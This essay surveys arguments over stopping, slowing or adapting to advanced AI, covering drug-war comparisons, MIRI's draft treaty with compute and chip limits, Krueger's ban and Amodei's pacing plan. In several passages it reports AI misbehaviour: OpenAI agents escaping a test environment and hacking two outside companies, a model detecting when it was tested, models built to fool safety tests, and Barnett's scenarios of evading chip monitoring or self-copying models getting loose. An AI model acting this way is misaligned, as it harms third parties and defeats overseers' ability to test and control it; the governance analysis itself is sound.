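The war on drugs is notorious for its enforcement as well as its failures, and some writers use the comparison to ask how police would enforce a ban on AI. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the 2023 letter, said that the US government was "clearly not going to start engaging in prohibition-era-style raids" on AI companies. It predicted that officials would rely on companies to report on themselves. Violations would then be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power, unlike uranium, are easy to get and have many innocent uses.

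Brookings mentioned Prohibition to argue that nobody would enforce a ban strictly enough, whereas people who fear a new drug war are worried about strict enforcement. Its claim about detection is also less convincing now. In 2023 it was easy to imagine a banned training run passing as one more job in an ordinary data centre. A government could hardly miss today's largest sites, although it would still have to establish what the chips inside were doing.

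Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*, feared that an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state" to avoid failing in the long run. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes this warning along with others like it, and rejects them.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has published the most detailed answer that draws on drug regulation. His *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to track all AI chips so that each can be sure the other is keeping to a joint limit. Alexander agrees that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and cartels. But he thinks the rules for chips would be more like those for Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine that is legal but controlled. The factories that make Xanax and the pharmacies that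 buy it register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and hardly anyone else notices the rules. There are fewer factories for AI chips than for Xanax, and they are owned by bigger companies.

This works well for the chips, which would remain a legal product with a registered chain of buyers. It works less well for another part of Plan A, which would require companies to stop training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander calls that a real loss of freedom, though he stresses that nobody would search people's computers for models they already have. He also concedes that governments might have to tax ordinary consumer hardware, or require it to use chips that cannot train AI, if factories were set to produce about twice as much of it as they do now. People who make the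 drug-war argument expect the controls to reach consumer hardware eventually, although a tax on laptops would be much milder than a raid.

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence often say that it would drive research underground. The Mindplex essay adapts a slogan about guns, warning that if superintelligence is banned, only outlaws will develop it. It describes criminals and terrorists building black-market versions from leaked code or in hidden labs, and rogue states such as North Korea doing the same in secret. It does not explain where a criminal gang would get tens of thousands of chips. If a gang could succeed with far fewer chips, the claim depends on the same shift in methods as the argument from the comment threads.

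Inside Telecom also attributes the "underground" claim to the opponents whose case it summarises. Yet ITIF, summarising Castro's position, warns that prohibition would "halt scientific progress", and Raus writes that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving. People who compare AI with drugs expect a ban to fail at home, whereas Castro and Raus seem to fear that it would succeed at home while China carried on. These objections are incompatible because research cannot both halt and flourish underground.

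### How widely people make the comparison

The drug-war comparison appears mostly in comment threads and opinion pieces, and the people who use it in print disagree about what it shows. Some use it to criticize unclear legal limits rather than to predict black markets. In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned the development of superintelligence within the city. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, told reporters the ban was like an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", because nobody would know where the line was. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ban, concedes that the city cannot currently enforce it.

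Cate's complaint is fair, but it is about drafting. Drug laws avoid the problem by listing substances by name, and an AI law would avoid it by setting a limit on compute. The council also dropped a proposal to fine users ("We're not going after the users," Rollo said), which makes the ordinance milder in that respect than most drug laws.

Others use the comparison with drugs to argue for regulation. The blog post *Inference is Adderall for computers* compares AI to a prescription stimulant and proposes that governments classify it like a controlled drug, with limits on production. It cites the drug industry's supply chain as a reason to think AI can be governed.

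In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, compared the people calling for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s. Fortune (2023) reported that he divided those supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining the country, and "Bootleggers", who expected to get rich by selling it illegally. He asked who would profit from regulating AI, and suspected the big AI companies. His argument is about motives, so it would hold even if a ban on AI worked perfectly.

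The belief that bans always backfire is much older than AI. Fair Observer's *Bans NEVER Work* applied it in 2026 to Britain's ban on social media for children under 16. The article argues that things become more attractive as soon as the law forbids them, and blames Prohibition for the rise of the Mafia. People who hear the drug-war argument about AI have probably heard this general version first, which may be why the AI argument seems familiar even though few have worked it out in print.

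### Whether talk of inevitability fulfils itself

Leach's complaint about the Senate hearings applies more widely. Legislators who believe a pause can't happen won't try to legislate one. Engineers who believe somebody else will build superintelligence anyway may decide to build it themselves. Each group then takes the other's conduct as proof that it was right. Tech Policy Press' *People have the right to refuse AI* argues similarly that AI's ubiquity in everyday use "is not inevitable if enough of us don't engage".

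Talk doesn't affect the first two premises, since published methods and downloaded weights will stay where they are whatever people believe about the future. The dispute is over whether it affects the race. The usual reply is that rivals act on what they stand to gain or lose, so a change of rhetoric in Washington would change nothing in Beijing. Amir describes the problem as one of trust, because each side would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had done so.

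A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose two governments each choose whether to build superintelligence. A government gains 10 points if it alone succeeds and loses 10 if it is left behind. If both succeed, neither gains a lead. In a catastrophe, each loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one builds or both do. The table gives the average result for the first government.

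| What the governments do | If the chance of catastrophe is 5% | If the chance of catastrophe is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first builds | +4.5 | −12 |
| Only the second builds | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both build | −5 | −20 |

When the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the first government does better by building no matter what the second does, so talk is irrelevant and the reply holds. When the chance is 20 per cent, the first government should build only if it expects its rival to build. A general belief that the race is unstoppable could then be enough to start one that neither side wants. With these values, the first government's best choice starts to depend on its rival's at about 9 per cent. The values are invented, and different ones would move that point, but the pattern is the same whenever a catastrophe is much worse than losing the race.

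An accelerationist who thinks the danger is small can therefore consistently say that the race will go on whatever anyone says about it. People who think superintelligence might well kill everyone are in a different position, because if governments came to share their fear, each would prefer that nobody built it. Telling those governments that the other side is bound to build it would make a race more likely. But reassurance alone would not prevent a race, because a government worried about its rival will want to check that the rival is not building it.

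Rollo is counting on expectations to work in the other direction. He admits OpenAI would not notice a fine of $2,500 a day, but he thinks legislators in higher office would have to take the subject seriously if hundreds of cities passed the same law. Bloomington may be the first city to try, and Cate says everyone he sent the news to laughed out loud.

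## The case that AI can still be stopped

Like the fatalists, people who want to stop AI do not expect anyone to forget how to train a model or to recover weights that the public has already downloaded. Most also agree that a country that stopped alone would achieve little. They want every country to stop training more capable models, and they think this is still possible because such training needs huge numbers of chips, which only a few companies can make.

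Some campaigners for stopping AI agree with Castro that an American halt would not make China stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The campaign group ControlAI opposes even a ban on new American data centres. Leahy and Alfour explain in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies would build abroad or spend the money on better algorithms, while China would have no reason to follow. ControlAI wants an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

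### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a shorter version. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and update the limits. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

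The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code against a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement, to prevent anyone from turning a published model into a much stronger one.

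These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no company could legally train such a model again. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the main limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can tell before a training run what the model will be able to do. The ban would therefore cover much more than superintelligence, although the technical body could make exceptions for systems such as medical models and self-driving cars.

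To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that the industry relied on for several years. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Companies could keep owning their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them and use them remotely.

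The number 16 comes from a calculation that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters would reach those totals much sooner, so governments would start with those clusters.

| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
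| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time an illegal run started on the first day would reach the limit. The largest could finish such a run in an afternoon, but they are also the easiest to find. This timetable comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to round up every cluster above the limit. Two years is probably more realistic for the small clusters, since Scher and colleagues admit that those with fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to locate.

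New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under an international agreement, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

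Inspectors would then have to make sure that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so one option is to connect them with slow cables. If no method gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

### The limits on research

A cap on computation would prevent less each year as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Researchers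 could do some of this work under supervision, but the rest would be illegal to carry out, fund, teach or publish.

According to the drug-war argument, a ban pushes talented people towards methods that need few chips. MIRI's draft agreement would make that work illegal too, and Scher and colleagues suggest paying researchers to do something else, as a programme set up in the 1990s did for Soviet nuclear scientists. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues concede that it would be much harder to notice a handful of researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

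Castro's complaint about outlawing "the advancement of knowledge itself" is persuasive here. A cap on training alone would leave researchers free to publish new methods, but under MIRI's agreement they could go to prison for it, depending on each country's penalties. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that they see no other way to make a long halt work. If they are right, anyone who supports a decades-long halt has to accept some censorship of science, and campaigners who talk only about data centres are leaving that out.

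### Inspection, penalties and the first steps

A government that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. But each inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block inspections of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

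A country that broke the rules would first face closer monitoring, sanctions and the loss of chips. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage or bomb its facilities, and they could do the same to a country that had never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Governments would use force against data centres rather than people with chatbots, which is a real difference from the war on drugs. But an air strike on a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous than a drug raid. MIRI expects that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter most countries outside the agreement.

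Scher and colleagues sketch how the United States and China could reach an agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and each would start tracking its own chips. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing the inspection methods together. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened.

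### What people would keep and what they would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) argue that a ban can be narrow. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* they write that people could keep today's AI tools and self-driving cars, and that medical AI could keep advancing under supervision as long as it did not become too general. They are generally not fond of regulation, and believe that the US drug regulator causes more deaths than it prevents because it delays new medicines.

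They accept that individuals would lose something. On another companion page to the book, *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they suggest letting people own up to "(say) eight" H100s without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit. They argue that too low a limit would hamper a few interesting projects, whereas too high a limit would result in everyone dying.

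The two accountancy firms show how narrow such a ban would be. The firm that pays for a chatbot would keep it, without the upgrades. MIRI's draft also limits memory, to the 1,280 gigabytes that 16 H100s have in total. The other firm's two Mac Studios have 1,024 gigabytes and would be legal, but a third in the same office would put the firm over the limit if inspectors counted a Mac's memory in the same way as an AI chip's. Kimi K3 would not fit within the limit, since it takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to come down to eight H100s, the number that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. If the memory limit came down with it, to 640 gigabytes, the accountants could no longer run Muse Spark Open in their own office without monitoring.

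So the ban would be narrow for people who use hosted chatbots, but less so for those who want to run the largest open models privately. Everyone would also give up any benefits of better general models. Yudkowsky and Soares think society is mostly not clamouring for such models, but in the CBS poll 44 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to keep their current pace or go faster. Scher and colleagues are more open about the drawbacks, which they say include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and losses in financial markets.

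ControlAI's plan might affect everyday use more. Leahy and Alfour suggest sanctions or tariffs against countries that "automate too much of their economy", but they don't say how much is too much. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the assurance from Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, that a ban on superintelligence is not about AI in general.

### Krueger's argument for a simple ban

MIRI's agreement would be complicated to carry out. The AI researcher David Krueger thinks a simpler ban would be easier to enforce. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he compares an agreement between the United States and China that would let AI development continue under safety rules with one that would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

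Under safety rules, each government would need to be confident that no large share of the world's chips was being used for something forbidden. As long as factories keep making chips, some can go missing. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to take America's word that nobody was using the chips in secret. The governments would also have to agree on what to allow. No set of tests can yet establish that a model will not turn against its developers, and a developer can design a model to fool the tests. Each government would have reason to prefer tests that favoured its own country's models.

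A government that broke the safety rules would already have the chips. It might need months to train a stronger model, or only days to adapt an existing one, and its rivals would have no more time than that to respond, perhaps by force. If the chips and factories were gone, the government would need years to rebuild them, and its rivals could use that time to negotiate.

This last point is the most persuasive, and it counts against MIRI's agreement too. The agreement would leave most of the chips running, and its technical body would have to keep revising the list of permitted techniques and the boundaries of legal research. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips. They accept that a country might then need a decade or more to recover, but they think inspectors could monitor the chips well enough that the extra safety is not clearly worth the loss. Krueger doubts that a ban on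 training is enough, because people can use existing models to do AI research without training them further.

But Krueger's ban would be broad. Hosted chatbots run on the chips that he wants to remove, so the first accountancy firm would lose its service. Campaigners probably can't promise that people will keep their chatbots and also get the ban that is easiest to enforce. A commenter on another post, *Stop AI*, thought it basically impossible to dismantle the whole supply chain by agreement, and feared that doing so would leave society unable to advance technologically.

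### Political will

Krueger's comparison leaves politics aside, and a reader objected to this in the comments. The reader argued that safety rules fail because a government chooses to break them, which is as much a political decision as refusing to sign a ban. Krueger replied that one should imagine being able to choose any policy, but not being able to control how people behave afterwards. That is a fair way to compare how well two policies would hold up, but it does not show which one governments are more likely to adopt. The reader pointed out that someone can consistently think safety rules are harder to enforce and still prefer them because they are easier to pass. Krueger had left this position off his list of coherent views, and the reader seems to be right that it belongs there.

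Another reader held roughly that position and argued that legislators could pass mandatory safety standards in time, but that support for a hard pause was far from mature. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate about a pause, thinks people should not have to choose between the two. In *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements*, he argues that fraud and discrimination are matters for national law, while only a treaty can deal with a race between countries. Krueger answered that he did not mean to present the two as alternatives. He thinks countries could regulate AI much as they liked once a treaty removed the fear of falling behind.

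Krueger has also argued that a simple ban is more popular than it looks. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, he predicts that once people take the danger seriously, they will prefer "Stop AI" to technical schemes that they can't follow and that give governments great power over AI. He also expects many people to dislike the idea of humans becoming obsolete, even if the AI is perfectly safe. The polls do not support him so far, since both CBS and Quinnipiac found more people in favour of slowing AI down than of stopping it. Krueger could answer that most respondents are not yet frightened enough, but then his prediction depends on a change in public opinion that has not happened yet.

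Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. There has been some movement since. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain, and the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. But MIRI's plan cannot start without an American president who wants it, and Donald Trump wrote in September that whoever wins at AI wins, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*. Some of the support is also for measures short of a halt. In 2026, more than 150 German professors signed an appeal by the campaign group PauseAI that asked for red lines and binding safety standards.

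### How long stopping will remain possible

If governments do come round, they may find that they have waited too long. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments can still stop AI development but could lose the ability to. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make stopping harder and grades each by how easily anyone could undo it. In simplified form, they are:

| How easily governments could undo it | Developments |
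|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone finds ways to deceive the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states are unwilling to punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread beyond anyone's ability to track them; so does the production of new ones; training across many small sites becomes practical; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the United States and China lose their dominance or go to war |
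| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that training needs; a new approach to AI needs far less compute, or longer running makes existing models dangerous; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can copy itself and find its own computing power gets loose |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, and politicians can change their minds. The last row lists things that people have discovered or built. This is very close to the fatalists' argument that nobody can unlearn a method or recall a file, but Barnett draws the opposite conclusion, that governments should act before the discovery or the file exists. Barnett thinks even an unreleased model would be a lasting problem, because its developer could not prove to other countries that every copy was gone.

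The grades are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. Barnett also helped to write MIRI's agreement, and MIRI advocates a halt, so it has an interest in concluding that a halt is both possible and urgent. But much of the table doesn't depend on MIRI's outlook. Dally, who was arguing against restraint, also told the Senate that nobody could take back published algorithms.

Barnett warns that no clear signal will mark the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before it is trained, or how to measure whether a model could drive dangerous AI research on its own. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early. Miotti (2026) agrees in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging them not to wait for "another warning shot".

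If nobody can see the point of no return coming, it may already have passed. Barnett assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, so people could keep using them during a halt. But Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to develop a harmful successor. AI now writes more than 80 per cent of the software at Anthropic, up from a few per cent in early 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung. Writing code is only part of research, so this figure does not show that current models meet the definition. If they did, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and MIRI's agreement would no longer be enough.

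Barnett's immediate recommendations are much less demanding than a halt. Governments would find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, and keep chip factories in few countries. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could still support these steps as a precaution. By early August 2026, 1,376 employees of the largest AI companies had signed a similar call for the US government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary.

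## The case for slowing AI or adapting to it

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked for tools to slow AI, not for a halt. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who also signed, as saying that he and most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

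MIRI wants to stop AI training for decades. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously reject both that plan and the claim that it is too late to do anything. Some want to slow the most advanced work. Others would rather put the effort into defences, and still others think governments could stop AI but would do more harm than good by trying.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei asked for more regulation of AI each time he wrote about it in 2026. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments treat AI models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. Amodei thought the most powerful systems might soon look more like nuclear material than aircraft,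 but that it was too early to legislate for that.

By September, Amodei wanted developers to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the whole internet.

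His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way;
3. democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

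Training would continue under this plan. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would meanwhile keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States would not lose its lead by slowing down.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all backed the call on the day it appeared, but on different terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first concern, because a model can help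 build its successor without being released.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted a slowdown. But at the end of September, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### What a slowdown would consist of

At first it was unclear what the companies had agreed to do. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that none of them had named a model it would delay, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of tests or six months between models. Two months later the policy writer Anton Leicht still thought that "no one knows what that means". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that opponents will attack supporters for things the supporters don't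 want. Manheim said much the same about the 2023 debate.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a given country or worldwide. Applying this definition still requires someone to specify the level and choose the date.

Amodei gave some details on 30 November. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had also adopted a 14-day wait after training each new model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic would not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer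 wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading company, with an exception for safety work.

How much the waiting period would slow development depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose a company would need 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its old one. It has just trained a better model that would speed up the research, but it must keep using the old one until the waiting period ends. The table shows how many days the next model would take.

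| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| 3 times | 60 | 69 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

With a speed-up of 1.5 times, Anthropic's own rule delays the company by about five days. With a speed-up of ten times, a 90-day wait makes it take more than five times as long. So the rule has little effect now if AI is only a moderately useful assistant, but a large one if AI takes over most of the research, the case that worries Amodei. The effect would shrink again once the old model was fast enough to develop a successor in under 90 days, because the company could then finish before the wait was over. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait, which it would probably have to do.

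The law would also stop a company from training or releasing a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no values for the levels, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, similarly calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It suggests basing the levels partly on "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but post-training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore also use other tests, which are harder to agree on.

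A slowdown also has to last long enough to be useful. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

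Amodei's own figures partly support Lifland. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the United States slowed down alone, it would use up that lead before gaining the "year or two" Amodei hopes for. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but if they don't, his plan depends on China's cooperation almost as much as MIRI's does.

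### The charge of self-interest

Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, and rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that makes the most detailed version of the complaint, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models ten days after the first essay and again ten days before the share listing.

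The post fairly presents the evidence on the other side. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off the training run for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. An index company was also adding the shares to its index that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The complaint is stronger on verification. Evaluators with proper access could confirm a delay, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

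Critics also suspect the large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller ones out. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so a start-up would not have to comply until it reached the frontier. By then, the incumbents might have shaped the rules to suit themselves. But even if large companies stand to gain from regulation, that doesn't show the danger is imaginary.

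### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down together and that this made the subscriptions worth less. Their evidence includes the replies to Amodei's essay and the July letter, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

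AI companies say they can't slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that holds back for even a week can lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The outside testers then said they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it could often detect that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar requirements.

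Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and had asked the government to permit such discussions between companies. A law that set the same limits for everyone would mostly avoid it, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other. The suit is therefore a stronger argument against a slowdown that companies agree among themselves than against one required by law.

### Using the time to adapt

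Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks governments should put less effort into keeping dangerous abilities in few hands. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that once one company has reached an ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. To contain the ability, a government would have to control more and more people, using increasingly intrusive methods. Toner would instead use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading developer first reaches an ability and when it becomes widely available.

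Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion from a calmer view of the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions took that long to adopt them. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from dangerous tools and recovering from it, to nonproliferation, which means keeping those tools from spreading. For example, a model can't reliably refuse to write a phishing email (a fake message that tricks people into giving away passwords) because the person asking need not reveal what it is for. An email filter has a better chance of stopping the message because it can detect a suspicious sender address.

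AI companies have used parts of this argument for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that releasing stronger models gradually would give people and institutions time to adapt. Axios reports that after the hacking incident in July 2026, Altman said developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" around its new abilities. His remark combines slowing AI with adapting to it, since a slowdown would give society more time to adapt.

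### How a buffer might work

Anthropic's Mythos gives an idea of the timescale. Amodei regards the model as proof that AI has become a danger to computer security, and he has said that Anthropic held it back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind at cyber tasks. If their makers had to learn from the released version of Mythos, they would catch up around the end of the year, ten or eleven months after February. If they developed the same abilities independently, they would catch up in August or September, whatever Anthropic did.

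Suppose a model like this finds 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used operating system. In the first month, the model's developer quietly gives access to the system's maker, which fixes 200 flaws a month for five months. The maker releases each batch of fixes at the end of the month, and half of the computers still missing a fix install it in each following month. The two accountancy firms would only have to leave automatic updates switched on.

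The number of openings left for an attacker depends heavily on when a cheap copy of the model arrives. If it arrives after four months, 58 per cent of the original openings remain, counting each flaw on each computer as one opening. The figure falls to 10 per cent after seven months and about 1 per cent after ten. So three extra months, whether from a slowdown or from luck, can remove most of the remaining openings. The delay helps only if the developer shares the model with defenders first, since no repairs would be made in that time if it kept the model entirely to itself.

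Real defenders would do worse than this. Some old machines in hospitals and factories never receive updates, and if one computer in twenty is like that, at least 5 per cent of computers always remain vulnerable. Attackers can also study each fix to find out which flaw it repairs.

A buffer of a few months may be nearly useless against biological weapons. Software companies can copy a fix to a billion computers overnight, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get regulatory approval, and that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Governments could prepare in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling masks, but they would have to start well before any model gained the dangerous ability.

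A buffer also helps only if the first developer has its own model under control. Toner's essay is about misuse by people who get hold of a capability later, but the OpenAI agents that hacked two companies in July had not spread to anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary precautions, such as limited permissions and monitoring, to keep AI under control, but the agents got out of a locked test environment, which was a precaution of that type. The incident does fit their view in one respect, because the damage was small and OpenAI paused its training in response. Supporters of a ban would answer that society can learn from small accidents but might not survive the first accident with a superintelligence.

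### Whether stopping AI would do more harm than good

Someone can think a halt would work and still oppose it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. Mowshowitz would therefore like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful to ask anyone who objects to a ban, because it separates people who think a ban is unachievable from those who would not want one anyway.

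Nora Belrose belongs at least partly to the second group. Besides predicting illegal labs and a surplus of hardware, Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would hold back safety research. Researchers learn how to control models by building and testing them, so during a pause they would have to prepare for more capable systems without any to study.

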